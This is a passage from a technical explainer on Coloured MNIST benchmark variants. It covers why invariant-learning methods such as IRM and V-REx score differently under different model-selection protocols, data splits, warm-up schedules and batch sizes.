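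ERM's 65.0% is also less surprising than it looks, because the best rule for the pooled training data combines digit and colour and would score about 70% at test. On the original task, the best rule for the pooled data scores 10%.

*Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2026) lets colour affect the label. Colour depends on whether the digit is even or odd, with the same probabilities in every environment. In the "causal regime", the program then draws the label from probabilities that depend on both digit and colour. Changing the colour shifts the probability of label 1 by 20, 30 or 40 percentage points in the three training environments, so a model that discards colour loses information about the label. At test, the shift may be 30 points, zero, or 20 to 40 points in the opposite direction.

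They report the gap between each method's accuracy and the best attainable accuracy in the same test environment. This avoids much of the confusion, because these gaps are easier to compare across variants than raw scores.

### What the same score means on each version

The first table lists the main differences. The colour rates are the percentages of images whose colour disagrees with the label, unless stated otherwise.

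| Version | Label | Label noise | Colour rates in training | Colour rate at test | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arjovsky and colleagues | 0–4 or 5–9 | 25% | 10, 20 | 90 | 14×14 pixels, two channels; separate digits; no validation set |
| DomainBed | 0–4 or 5–9 | 25% | 10, 20 | 90 (other environments also tested) | 28×28 pixels, two channels; separate digits; 20% held out |
| *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* | 0–4 or 5–9 | 25% | 10, 20 | 90 | 28×28 pixels, two channels; 30,000 digits per training environment |
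| *GRIT* | 0–4 or 5–9 | 25% | 10, 20 | 90 | CLIP features; separate digits; 10,000 validation digits |
| ColoredMNIST-01 | Two classes | 10% | 20, 25 | 90 | Shape is the better clue |
| *Deceptive Risk Minimization* | 0–4 or 5–9 | 25% | 10, 40 | 90 | One ordered sequence |
| Behnam and Wang | Ten digits | None | 25 (against parity) | 75 (against parity) | 28×28 pixels, three channels; separate digits |
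| Slavutsky and colleagues | Set by hidden type | 5% within each type | 11, 18, 26, 42, 58, 74 | 89 | 5,000 images per training environment; cross-validation |
| Slavutsky and Blei | Drawn from parity and colour | Varies | 37.5 (against parity) | 37.5 (against parity) | Three training and five test environments |

The second table gives reference accuracies for a model that recognises every digit. The row for Behnam and Wang assumes the 75% colouring, with the larger environment as the training set.

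| Version | Colour only, training | Colour only, test | Shape only, training | Shape only, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rates, reversed test | 85% | 10% | 75% | 75% |
| *Deceptive Risk Minimization* | 75% | 10% | 75% | 75% |
| ColoredMNIST-01 | 77.5% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Behnam and Wang | 16% | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Slavutsky and colleagues | 62% | 11% | 57% | 47% |

A test accuracy of 75% matches the shape-only ceiling on the original task but is 15 points below it on ColoredMNIST-01. In the ten-class version, a model with that accuracy misclassifies a quarter of the digits, and in the version with hidden types, no shape-only model could reach it. Raw scores from different rows therefore can't be ranked against each other, and neither can gains over ERM, because ERM's own accuracy differs between rows. Equal reference accuracies aren't enough to make scores comparable either,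 as the GRIT results show.

### Digits that appear in more than one environment

The original code gives every environment its own handwritten digits. A programmer reimplementing it might instead colour the whole MNIST set once per environment, which is simpler and produces more images. The colour rates would be correct, but each handwritten digit would appear in every environment, so information could leak between them.

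The most serious case is overlap between the training and test sets. If test copies of training digits keep their training labels, a network can memorise which labels the program flipped and so score above 75%, the most it could achieve from shape alone. For example, a network that ignores colour and has memorised 40% of the flipped labels scores 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 85% at test, and a reader might wrongly conclude that it predicts the opposite of what colour suggests.

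If the program draws new label noise for the test copies, memorising lowers test accuracy. A remembered label matches the new one only when both draws kept the provisional label or both flipped it, which happens in 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of cases. A network that ignored colour but had memorised every training label would therefore score 62.5%, which someone might mistake for an ordinary, slightly weak IRM run.

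Overlap between the two training environments is harder to notice. With independent colour draws at 10% and 20%, a digit that appears in both environments changes colour with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%. If its label stays the same, the two copies form the kind of pair that *GRIT* supplies on purpose. A set of 25,000 shared digits would contain about 6,500 such pairs, and the GRIT method needs 256 to raise ERM's accuracy from 17.0% to 67.9%. Standard IRM and REx do not pair the copies, so they would probably gain less from them.

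A reimplementation with this mistake might, however, train more reliably than the official code. At the 2019 penalty weight, chance differences in label noise between the environments can make a constant output score better than predictions based on shape. These differences disappear when both environments contain the same digits with the same noisy labels.

Digits can also leak between the training and validation sets. Suppose a program makes three coloured copies of each digit, shuffles all the copies and holds out 20%. A held-out image has two other copies, and the chance that at least one of them is in the training set is 1 − 0.2² = 96%. *GRIT* avoids this by dividing the digits before colouring them. Each validation digit appears three times, but never in training, so the only drawback is that 30,000 validation images carry less information than 30,000 different digits would. Publishing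 the MNIST index numbers used in each environment would let anyone check for overlap with a few lines of code.

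## Why does the same method score near 68% under one protocol and near 52% under another?

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports two scores for V-REx on Coloured MNIST, 68.7% and 52.1%. They differ because they measure different quantities and the settings were chosen differently. The 68.7% is the accuracy in the reversed environment, with settings found by a search that used test labels. The 52.1% is an average over three choices of test environment, with settings chosen using only the training environments. In that second experiment, V-REx scored only about 10% in the reversed environment, almost 60 points lower than in the first.

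The second experiment also gave 51.8% for IRM and 52.0% for ERM. All three methods followed colour when it helped and learned to read digits when it didn't, so these scores don't mean that the methods were guessing, which would give 50%.

### The DomainBed protocol

The lower scores come from DomainBed, a testbed that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They built it because papers used different datasets, networks and tuning practices, so a method could appear better only because it had been tuned better.

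Coloured MNIST has three environments, and each takes a turn as the test set, which gives three rounds of training and testing. In each round, DomainBed draws 20 random combinations of settings per method, trains a network with each, and uses a selection rule to pick one. It holds out a fifth of every environment for this selection only. It uses the rest for training or, in the test environment, for the final score. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, so their standard errors include variation from the random search. They trained 45,900 networks in total across nine methods and seven datasets.

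The study compared three model-selection rules. Training-environment validation picks the network with the highest accuracy on held-back images pooled from the training environments. For each combination of settings, leave-one-out cross-validation trains one extra network per training environment, leaving that environment out of training and scoring the network on it. It then trains on all the training environments with the combination that has the best average score. Oracle selection picks the network with the highest accuracy on held-back images from the test environment.

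Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed the oracle to evaluate each of the 20 combinations only once, using only the final state of each network, so it couldn't stop a run when accuracy happened to be high.

The REx paper used training-environment validation, the most common of these rules, for its DomainBed experiment. It ran V-REx and took the IRM and ERM figures from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz.

### Where the 52% comes from

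When the test set is the environment in which colour disagrees with the label 10% of the time, the method trains on the environments with 20% and 90% disagreement. Their pooled disagreement rate is 55%, so colour barely helps predict the label. When the 20% environment is the test set, the training rates are 10% and 90%, which average exactly 50%, so colour doesn't help at all. In both rounds, ERM fits the training data better by learning shape than by learning colour, and a model that read every digit correctly would score 75%.

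Only the third round, which tests on the reversed environment, resembles the original experiment. Training disagreement averages 15%, so ERM follows colour and scores 10%. The expected average over the three rounds is (75 + 75 + 10)/3 ≈ 53%.

The per-environment scores of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz match this closely. Each column below is labelled with the test environment's rate of colour disagreement.

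| Selection rule | Method | 10% | 20% | 90% (reversed) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | ERM | 72.7% | 73.2% | 10.0% | 52.0% |
| Training-environment validation | IRM | 72.0% | 73.2% | 10.1% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | ERM | 46.0% | 46.6% | 10.0% | 34.2% |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | IRM | 49.3% | 49.5% | 10.0% | 36.3% |
| Oracle selection | ERM | 72.3% | 73.1% | 30.0% | 58.5% |
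| Oracle selection | IRM | 72.7% | 72.8% | 65.2% | 70.2% |

The REx paper gives only the average for V-REx, but 52.1% almost has to come from two scores near 73% and one near 10%. A later DomainBed run, reprinted in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2026), shows the same pattern, with V-REx scoring 72.4%, 72.9% and 10.2%, an average of 51.8%. IRM, previously just behind ERM, is just ahead of it in this run, with an average of 52.0% against 51.5%, so the order of the three methods at this level is uninformative.

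V-REx's low DomainBed score comes from its failure in the reversed environment, not from averaging. If it had kept its original 68.7% there and scored 73% in the other two rounds, its average would have been about 71.6%, higher than the original figure. Averaging does make the failure harder to see, because an average of 52% looks like guessing when the 10% accuracy in the reversed environment is far worse than that.

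A method can also raise its average by relying on colour instead of shape. Adaptive risk minimisation (ARM), which adjusts its predictions to each new environment, is the best baseline in the later run, with an average of 56.2%. Its lead comes mainly from the round with 10% disagreement, where it scored 82.0%. No model can reach that from shape alone, so ARM must have used colour. In the reversed environment it scored 10.2%, like the others. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2022) reports the same pattern in its own runs and argues for reporting the worst environment next to the average.

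### Why validation on the training environments selects colour

When the reversed environment is the test set, the validation images come from the environments with 10% and 20% disagreement. A colour-only model classifies 85% of them correctly, and a perfect shape-only model classifies 75% correctly. Selecting the model with the highest validation accuracy therefore discards the models that the invariance penalty is meant to produce.

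Sampling noise is too small to make validation favour the shape model. DomainBed's three environments have about 23,300 images each, so the pooled validation set has about 9,300. The two models' accuracies differ by 10 points, and the standard error of that difference is roughly 0.6 points on a set of that size. More validation data would reduce the standard error and make the wrong choice more certain.

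Models that use some colour fare no better. Take a network that reads digits perfectly and follows colour in a share $q$ of the cases where colour and shape disagree. Its accuracies are

$$\text{validation}=75+10q,\qquad \text{reversed environment}=75-65q \quad\text{(in \%)}.$$

Each one-point gain in validation accuracy comes with a 6.5-point drop in test accuracy. A slightly more invariant candidate always scores slightly lower on validation, so the selection rule favours greater reliance on colour across the whole range.

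This requires at least one of the 20 candidates to follow colour, and with IRM at least one practically always does. DomainBed draws the IRM penalty weight between 0.1 and 100,000, evenly on a logarithmic scale. In the worked example with log loss, the shape predictor had a lower IRMv1 objective than a good mixture of colour and shape only when the weight exceeded about 62. Slightly more than half of DomainBed's draws exceed 62, so the chance that all 20 do is about four in a million. At a weight of 0.1, IRM is practically the same as ERM, and such a candidate gets the highest validation score. This would explain why IRM's 10.1% is indistinguishable from ERM's 10.0%.

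The search range matters as much as the selection rule. If every candidate had a strong penalty and a short warm-up, most of the models would largely ignore colour, and the same validation would often pick one that recognises digits well. But anyone who narrows the range this way has already assumed that colour is unreliable.

### Why cross-validation does even worse

Leave-one-out cross-validation lowers ERM's accuracy on Coloured MNIST from 52.0% to 34.2%, even though it seems more suitable because it scores each network in an environment that the network wasn't trained on.

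Only two training environments are available, so each extra network trains on just one. In the round that tests on 10% disagreement, one extra network trains on 20% disagreement, learns to follow colour, and scores about 10% in the reversed environment. The other trains on the reversed environment, learns the opposite rule, and scores about 20% where disagreement is 20%. Settings that let a network learn properly therefore average about 15% in this cross-validation, while settings that leave it unable to learn anything average 50%.

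The rule favours settings under which networks barely learn. Networks trained with those settings probably barely learn from the full training data either, which would explain the ERM scores of 46.0% and 46.6% in rounds where ERM can easily reach 73%. An invariance penalty does not help here, because a network trained on a single environment has no other environment to compare it with. The variance in V-REx, for example, is then always zero.

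When the reversed environment is used for testing, colour predicts the label in the same direction in both remaining environments. A network that relies on colour scores 80% in one and 90% in the other, above the 75% achievable from digit shape, so the rule selects the colour-based network again.

### What oracle selection reveals

With oracle selection, IRM's accuracy in the reversed environment rises from 10.1% to 65.2%, with a standard error of 0.8 points. This is close to the original result of 66.9% and to the 65.6% from the 2022 rerun with nearly the same code, although Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a different network (convolutional, with larger images), different search ranges and fewer trials. Their study therefore contains one of the better reproductions of IRM's Coloured MNIST score, even though it is known as the one in which IRM failed.

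It also corrects the comparison with ERM, because both methods get the same access to test labels. ERM rises from 10.0% to 30.0%, and IRM's lead shrinks from the original 50 points to 35. Anyone who compares IRM's 65.2% with ERM's 10.0% credits the penalty with 20 points that selection alone can produce. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn against this kind of comparison.

Even the 35 points need some care, because a model that always predicts the same class scores 50% in the reversed environment. If a search contains even one run that collapsed in this way, oracle selection guarantees about 50%, which is 20 points more than ERM achieved. MMD, which makes the distribution of the network's features similar across environments, scored 50.2% with a standard error of 0.3, which may well reflect collapse. IRM scored 15 points above this 50% floor, which is the strongest evidence in the table that the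 penalty taught a network to use shape instead of colour.

There is less evidence for V-REx under oracle selection because the 2020 study did not include it. Salaudeen and Koyejo ran it in their version of DomainBed and reported 70.2%, 70.8% and 49.7% for the three rounds. In the same comparison, IRM scored 51.0% in the reversed environment and ERM scored 26.5%. They used default settings for these methods instead of a 20-draw search, which probably explains why their IRM score is 14 points below the earlier one. Both invariance methods clearly beat ERM, but scores near 50% could also come from collapse.

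Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz correctly concluded that no method beat ERM's average across all seven datasets by more than one point under any of the three selection rules. The choice of rule affected scores far less on the photographic datasets than on Coloured MNIST, where IRM beat ERM by almost 12 points under oracle selection, even after averaging over the three rounds.

### Which score should count?

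Oracle selection relies on labels that a user facing a new environment wouldn't have. If the labels were available, they would be better used for training. DomainBed's oracle selection uses about 4,700 labelled images from the reversed environment. If these were added to the training data and each counted three times, colour would agree with the label in only about 65% of the pooled data. Shape agrees with it in 75%, so a model trained in the ordinary way, without any penalty, would do better by relying on shape. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that without limits on access one could simply train on the test environment, and they do not regard oracle selection as a valid way to benchmark.

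Salaudeen and Koyejo object to selecting models by validation accuracy on the training environments, because this favours whichever model fits those environments best, which is what ERM already optimises. A method designed to give up training accuracy can't beat ERM on this criterion. The arithmetic on Coloured MNIST supports their objection.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz largely accept this. They treat choosing the settings as a separate learning problem, which needs its own assumption about how test data relate to training data. Training-environment validation assumes that the two are similar, while cross-validation assumes that all environments, including the test one, come from a common pool. They argue that whoever proposes a method should also say how to choose its settings, and that a method without such a rule is incomplete.

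Oracle selection shows whether the search contained a model that ignores colour, and for IRM it did. Validation on the training environments selects the model a user would have ended up with, which follows colour. Almost any penalty would have got the same 52% from a search that included very weak settings, so the score is poor evidence against the penalties. But it is good evidence that IRM and V-REx, as published, do not give a user enough guidance to find the right model on this task.

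### Selection rules that do without test labels

One of several proposals is to select models by the full training objective, including the penalty, instead of by accuracy. However, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* reports that the lowest objective was a poor predictor of test performance.

Another idea is to tune on a related problem. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit the REx paper with suggesting that one choose settings that do well across all environments of a separate dataset, and note that this works only if the two datasets are similar enough. The REx paper did something similar with simulated robots, tuning on one control task and reporting results on two others. For Coloured MNIST, one would need another dataset with a clue that reverses, and labels that reveal the reversal. *GRIT*'s extra validation environment meets this need more directly, but it changes the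 task.

Salaudeen and Koyejo's own method, TCRI, trains a network with two sets of features, one meant to hold what is stable across environments and the other what is specific to each. In Coloured MNIST the colour is a noisy copy of the final label, so among images with the same label, colour carries no information about the digit. If the network has separated digit from colour properly, the two sets of features should therefore be statistically independent among those images. Salaudeen and Koyejo use held-back training images to measure how much dependence remains between the two sets, and select the model with the least.

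The better of Salaudeen and Koyejo's two versions scored 54.7%, 60.1% and 53.0% in the three rounds. They stress that its worst score is 53.0%, against 10.0% for ERM, IRM and V-REx under ordinary validation. But a constant predictor would have a worst score of 50%, and it would also pass the independence test perfectly, because a constant is independent of everything. Although the training loss has terms that discourage such uninformative features, the selection score has none. The rule does avoid models that follow colour, but the models it selects are only slightly better than a constant predictor. Salaudeen and Koyejo partly concede this when they note the gap to 75%.

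One can also avoid selection and report how often a method works. The REx paper did this for three harder variants of Coloured MNIST, in which the training environments also differed in their mix of classes, digits or shades of colour. It drew 340 random combinations of settings for each degree of imbalance and counted how many scored above 50% at test. Under strong imbalance, none of the combinations succeeded for IRM, while 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% succeeded for V-REx in the three variants. This approach still requires test labels, and the percentages depend on the search ranges, but a prospective user learns much more from a success rate of 2% than from the best score.

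### Training error against test error in 2026

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim show the selection problem in a plot. They trained networks with their own method, causal robust optimisation (CRO), saved them at many points during training, and plotted each one's error on held-back training images (validation error) against its error in the test environment. In the rounds that test on 10% and 20% disagreement, the points lie close to the diagonal, so validation error is a reliable guide to test error. It is unreliable in the reversed round, where networks with the same validation error have widely different test errors. Many of those with validation errors of 35% to 42% have test errors of 22% to 30%.

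CRO first trains a network in the ordinary way. An adversary then alters the network's internal features to construct difficult but plausible test distributions, and the classifier learns to minimise its worst loss over all the distributions constructed so far. With 20 combinations of settings, three seeds and training-environment validation, CRO scored 76.0% in the reversed environment, where every baseline scored about 10%. Its average over the three rounds was 73.5%.

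This result shows that not every method fails under training-environment validation. The rule only ranks the candidates that a method produces. A colour-following network has a training error of about 15%, so the rule would have ranked it above the networks just described. CRO's candidates therefore presumably included no such network.

The 76.0% is also suspiciously high. Shape alone can give 75% at most, and the same kind of network scored 72.1% and 72.4% in the rounds where colour did not help. The plot suggests an explanation. In the middle of the ranges above, a network is right on 61.5% of the training images and 74% of the reversed ones. By the calculation used earlier for IRM, it is about 12.5/0.75 ≈ 17 points less accurate on images whose colour agrees with their label, so it has learned to favour the label opposite to the one the colour indicates. If the selected networks are like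 this, CRO has replaced one dependence on colour with a weaker one in the opposite direction, which raises accuracy in the reversed environment.

### Testing at nineteen colour rates

A model can score well in a single test environment where colour usually disagrees with the label by predicting the opposite of what colour suggests, so that test can't reveal the model's reliance on colour. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* addressed this in 2023 by testing each trained model at 19 rates of colour disagreement, from 5% to 95% in steps of five percentage points, with fresh test data each time.

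The ranking of the methods depended on the rate. At the usual 90%, IRM Games, which gives each environment its own classifier and averages their predictions, came first, Fishr second and IRMv1 last. Below about 40%, the order was reversed. A paper that tested only one rate could therefore have reported IRMv1, the oldest of the three, as either the worst or the best.

| Method | Average accuracy over 19 rates | Gap between best and worst rate |
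|---|---|---|
| Greyscale baseline | 73.4% | 0.3 points |
| Fishr | 67.5% | 4.4 points |
| V-REx | 67.4% | 3.8 points |
| IRMv1 | 67.1% | 3.4 points |
| IRM Games | 65.7% | 8.8 points |
| ERM | 49.2% | 90.7 points |

These figures are for the original training procedure, which uses all the data in each step. The same paper elsewhere gives Fishr's average as 67.05%, just below IRMv1's 67.13%. Differences of this size are comparable to the variation between runs, so the order of Fishr, V-REx and IRMv1 is uncertain. The large gap for IRM Games is more certain. Since its accuracy was relatively high at the 90% rate and low at small rates, it too must have tended to predict against the colour, by about 8.8/0.9 ≈ 10 points.

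ERM also averages about 50% without guessing. The 19 rates are symmetric around 50%, so a model that follows only colour is right half the time overall, scoring 95% at one end and 5% at the other. ERM's gap of 90.7 points shows that it relies on colour. The gap alone would be just as misleading as the average, because a constant predictor has a gap near zero. A model has learned to rely on shape only if its average is near the greyscale baseline and its gap is small.

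Nineteen environments are more than the task requires. If $a$ is a fixed model's accuracy on images whose colour agrees with the label, $d$ its accuracy on the others, and $p$ the rate of disagreement, then its accuracy is

$$(1-p)\,a+p\,d.$$

This is a straight line in $p$, so apart from sampling noise, the results at two well-separated rates determine the results at all the others. For a trained model, the usual reversed test set is enough on its own, because splitting its images by whether colour agrees with the label gives $a$ and $d$ directly. However, only a tenth of the images can be used to estimate $a$.

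## Which training details decide whether a run succeeds?

IRMv1 scores about 54% in the reversed environment when the full penalty applies from the first update, and about 69% with the same formula when a well-chosen period of ordinary training comes first. Whether a run succeeds, collapses or behaves like ERM can depend on any of the following: the timing of the penalty, the features the network has learned by then, the batch size, the width of the network and a few lines of code.

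### When the penalty starts too early

The settings selected for IRM in 2019 keep the penalty weight at 1 for 190 updates and then raise it to about 91,257. A small calculation shows why the delay matters. Take a predictor that uses only shape and gives every image log-odds of size $z$, in the direction the shape suggests. Write $\sigma(z)$ for the matching confidence, so that $z=0$ means 50%. Shape is right 75% of the time, so the gradient that IRMv1 squares is, in each environment,

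$$g(z)=z\,\big(\sigma(z)-0.75\big).$$

The penalty is zero at $z=0$, where the output is constant, and at $z=\ln 3\approx 1.10$, where the predictor is 75% confident. Between these points it peaks at about 63% confidence, where the squared gradients of the two environments add up to 0.0082. With a penalty weight of 1, this peak hardly matters because the ordinary loss falls much faster than the penalty rises. With a weight of 91,257, the peak becomes a barrier about 745 high, while the ordinary loss is only 0.26 lower at $z=\ln 3$ than at $z=0$.

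A newly initialised network gives outputs near zero, so it starts on the wrong side of the ridge. Gradient descent moves downhill in small steps and stalls at log-odds of about 0.00002. Outputs this small would still give the right class in this idealised example, but in a real network an equally small offset shared by all outputs is enough to put every image in the same class, which reduces accuracy to about 50%.

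V-REx has no such ridge for a predictor that uses only shape, because the predictor's losses in the two training environments are equal at every confidence level. But the first useful features a new network learns presumably respond to colour as well as shape. Colour makes the two losses differ, so a strong penalty pushes those features back towards zero. In practice, V-REx needs a warm-up as much as IRMv1 does.

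An appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports experiments that vary when the penalty weight increases. The best results came from increasing it abruptly after about 100 epochs and cutting the learning rate proportionally. In full-batch training an epoch is a single update, so this is earlier than the 190 updates inherited from IRM. An exponential schedule did significantly worse, although its accuracy stayed above 50%. But Reiinakano's reimplementation of IRM worked best with a gradual increase, so the evidence doesn't favour one shape of schedule in general.

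Waiting 100 epochs before applying the penalty gives the network time to learn the shape features that the penalty depends on. The network reaches 85% accuracy in training and 15% at test after only a few epochs, which suggests that it has learned only colour. However, its accuracy on greyscale images keeps rising after that point, because it is still learning to recognise shapes.

### When the penalty starts too late

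A network that trains for long enough begins to memorise individual images, including those with flipped labels, and both penalties then have little effect. Suppose it memorises the whole training set and gives each correct label a probability of 99.99%. Its loss is 0.0001 in both environments, so the variance in V-REx is zero. The IRMv1 gradient is about −0.0009 in each environment, so even at a weight of 91,257 the penalty is only 0.15. The network's total IRMv1 objective is therefore about 0.16, compared with 1.125 for the ideal shape predictor. This makes the memorising network the better solution on the training data, even though it could still rely on colour to classify new images.

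*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports a run that trained with plain ERM and only measured the two penalties. Both eventually shrank, even though neither was part of the training loss. A penalty added to the loss after this point has almost nothing left to reduce.

The warm-up therefore has to end after the network has learned to recognise shapes but before it memorises much. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* proposes a way to find this moment without test labels. The method is to hold out images in which colour agrees with the label 85% of the time, as it does on average in training, and to raise the penalty when accuracy on the training images begins to exceed accuracy on the held-out ones. On Coloured MNIST, raising the penalty at this moment gave the best test accuracy. But the idea came from looking at Coloured MNIST runs, and the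 2020 paper leaves testing it on a different task to future work.

### How much depends on the starting features

Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, measured how warm-up affects nine methods, including IRMv1, V-REx and Fishr. They trained each network with ERM for 0, 50, 100, 150, 200 or 250 epochs before switching to the method under test. For each warm-up length, they tried five penalty weights and chose both the weight and the stopping point by test accuracy.

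Without pre-training, all nine methods failed at all five weights. This is strong evidence, because the search used test labels and should have found any run that briefly did well. Pre-training helped, but the best length differed between methods, and pre-training for too long could lower performance by more than 20 points.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the penalties would at least preserve a good solution. They trained a network on digits without colour, which gave it the right features, then continued training on the coloured digits with the largest penalty weight in their search. Accuracy in the reversed environment gradually fell for all six methods they report. They suggest that the penalties are too weak to enforce the constraint, or that the constraint has other solutions that use colour. Memorisation could also contribute, since it lets a network lower both its loss and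 its penalty.

One remedy is the Bonsai algorithm, which builds a varied set of features before the invariance method starts.

1. Train a network with ERM on the pooled training data. It mostly learns colour.
2. Divide the images into those it classifies correctly and those it gets wrong.
3. Train a second network from scratch to minimise the loss in whichever group is currently worse.
4. Train a third network to reproduce the predictions of both, using one shared set of features.

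The third step finds shape because shape gives a lower loss than colour in the worse group. If the first network follows colour, colour is always right in one group and always wrong in the other. A colour-only predictor can't do better than a 50–50 guess in the worse group, so its loss there is at least 0.693. The program flips labels and colours independently, so shape is right for 75% of the examples in each group, and a shape-only predictor has a loss of 0.562 in both.

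The table gives test accuracy for ERM and four of the six invariance methods that Zhang and colleagues compared. In the last column, the features are frozen, so training can change only the final layer.

| Method | Random start | ERM pre-training | Bonsai start | Bonsai, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 54.0% | 68.9% | 66.5% | 69.9% |
| V-REx | 53.1% | 69.3% | 70.3% | 69.9% |
| Fishr | 53.9% | 69.2% | 70.2% | 69.4% |
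| IGA | 51.8% | 50.7% | 69.4% | 70.0% |
| ERM | 27.3% | 27.3% | 43.4% | 35.6% |

IGA, which penalises differences between the environments' gradients, gained almost 20 points from Bonsai. IRMv1 and V-REx gained at most one point over the best ERM pre-training, and IRMv1 did worse with Bonsai unless the features were frozen. For these two methods, ERM pre-training of the right length works nearly as well as Bonsai, which is much more elaborate. However, the comparison favours ERM pre-training, because Zhang and colleagues picked the best of five lengths by test accuracy. The same kind of selection helps explain why their ERM baseline scored 27.3%, compared with 17.1% in the 2019 experiments.

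The bottom row shows that the penalties still improve accuracy. The frozen Bonsai features represent both colour and shape, but ERM on top of them reaches only 35.6%. IRMv1 and V-REx reach 69.9% with the same features, about two points below the 72.1% of a network trained without colour.

Keeping only Bonsai's second network would be unreliable, because the second-easiest feature to learn is the right one only if the task was designed that way. Zhang and colleagues tested a related method, PI, which looks for this feature. PI scored 70.9% on the standard task but 51.0% on a version in which shape predicts the label better than colour. V-REx with frozen Bonsai features scored 84.0% on that version.

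### Why IRMv1 depends on earlier training

In 2023, Chen and colleagues offered a theoretical explanation based on a simplified two-layer network. They proved that training from a random start with a heavily weighted IRMv1 penalty reduces the penalty almost to zero while the network learns almost nothing about either the invariant or the spurious feature. If ERM has first learned both features fully, the next IRMv1 update strengthens the invariant feature and weakens the spurious one. If ERM has learned the spurious feature but hardly any of the invariant one, the next update weakens the invariant feature as well.

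The last two results concern a single update in a network without nonlinear activations, so they indicate the direction of an effect but not the final accuracy. They also don't explain why long pre-training hurts. In this theory, more pre-training is better because its conditions exclude memorisation.

Chen and colleagues' own algorithm, Feature Augmented Training (FeAT), resembles Bonsai but trains one network throughout instead of merging several. Each round trains the network on images that earlier rounds misclassified, with an extra loss term to preserve performance on the images those rounds classified correctly. Training stops when a new round adds nothing useful or degrades what the network has already learned.

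The experiments compared starting points on the standard task and on ColoredMNIST-01, the variant in which shape predicts the label better than colour does. The features were frozen for all results except those in the first column.

| Task and method | ERM features, not frozen | ERM features | Bonsai features | FeAT features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, IRMv1 | 67.3% | 59.8% | 70.3% | 70.6% |
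| Standard, V-REx | 68.6% | 66.0% | 70.3% | 70.8% |
| ColoredMNIST-01, IRMv1 | 76.9% | 73.8% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
| ColoredMNIST-01, V-REx | 83.5% | 81.2% | 82.6% | 84.7% |

FeAT and Bonsai perform about equally on the standard task, where the differences between them are no larger than the spread between runs. FeAT's advantage is clearer on ColoredMNIST-01, at least for IRMv1. The claim that invariance methods rarely learn new features also needs qualifying. In the first two columns, IRMv1 did 7.5 points better on the standard task when it could adjust the ERM features than when they were frozen, although the frozen runs had a spread of 4.5 points.

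Stopping at the right round matters as much for FeAT as the length of warm-up does for IRM. The network scored 11.1% in the reversed environment after the first round, 70.6% after the second and 10.1% after the third. In the third round, accuracy on the images that the network was supposed to retain also fell, from 88.1% to 43.8%. It is harder to say what the invariance penalty contributes, because the network reached 70.6% before any penalty was applied, and IRMv1 on FeAT features also ends at 70.6%.

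More recent methods such as CRO also separate learning features from choosing among them. But rich features don't guarantee a good result. In *GRIT*, IRMv1 and V-REx both stayed below 60% on frozen CLIP features, which come from far more varied data than MNIST.

### Full batches and small batches

The 2019 code computes every update from all 50,000 training images, and most later studies of Coloured MNIST copied this. In 2023, *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* compared this full-batch training with batches of 1,024 images. The table gives the average accuracy over that paper's 19 colour rates and the difference in accuracy between the best and worst rates.

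| Method | Average, full batch | Average, small batch | Gap, full batch | Gap, small batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 67.13% | 68.33% | 3.43 points | 2.04 points |
| IRMv0 | 65.39% | 68.37% | 4.69 points | 1.32 points |
| V-REx | 67.42% | 68.42% | 3.76 points | 1.65 points |
| IRM Games | 65.69% | 67.73% | 8.75 points | 1.67 points |
| Fishr | 67.49% | 68.69% | 4.37 points | 2.13 points |

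IRMv0 is a variant of IRMv1 that trains the classifier $w$ instead of fixing it at 1. It looks clearly worse than IRMv1 with full batches but equals it with small batches. Across all seven methods in the study, the gap between the best and worst averages shrinks from 2.5 points with full batches to 1.1 with small batches. Much of the apparent ranking of these methods may therefore reflect how well each one works with full-batch training.

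The paper gives three different full-batch averages for Fishr (67.88%, 67.49% and 67.05%), so Fishr's gain from small batches is 0.8, 1.2 or 1.6 points, depending on which average is right.

*What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* attributes the improvement from small batches to the randomness they add to each update, which can help a network leave a poor solution that full-batch training would settle into. Plots of the loss around the trained IRMv1 networks support this explanation, because the loss rises more gently around the small-batch solution. Three techniques designed to improve large-batch training also helped, but less. The best of them, sharpness-aware minimisation, raised the average over the seven methods from 67.02% to 67.63%, while small batches raised it to 68.44%.

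But the runs differed in more than batch size. The full-batch runs kept the original settings, whereas the 2023 study retuned the penalty weight, warm-up and learning rate for small batches. Full-batch training also made 500 updates, while 200 epochs in batches of 1,024 make about 5,000 to 10,000, depending on whether the 1,024 images come from each environment or from both together. The gains are several times larger than chance would explain, but no one can tell from these runs how much comes from small-batch noise, from tuning or from longer training.

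Anyone who changes the batch size also has to convert the warm-up length. In the original code, each step is one epoch, so 190 steps equal 190 epochs. With batches of 1,024 drawn from the pooled data, a warm-up of 190 steps covers fewer than four epochs and may be too short for the model to learn shape. A warm-up of 190 epochs takes more than 9,000 steps and may be long enough for the model to memorise many images. The small-batch runs used 50 epochs.

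### Wide networks and small training sets

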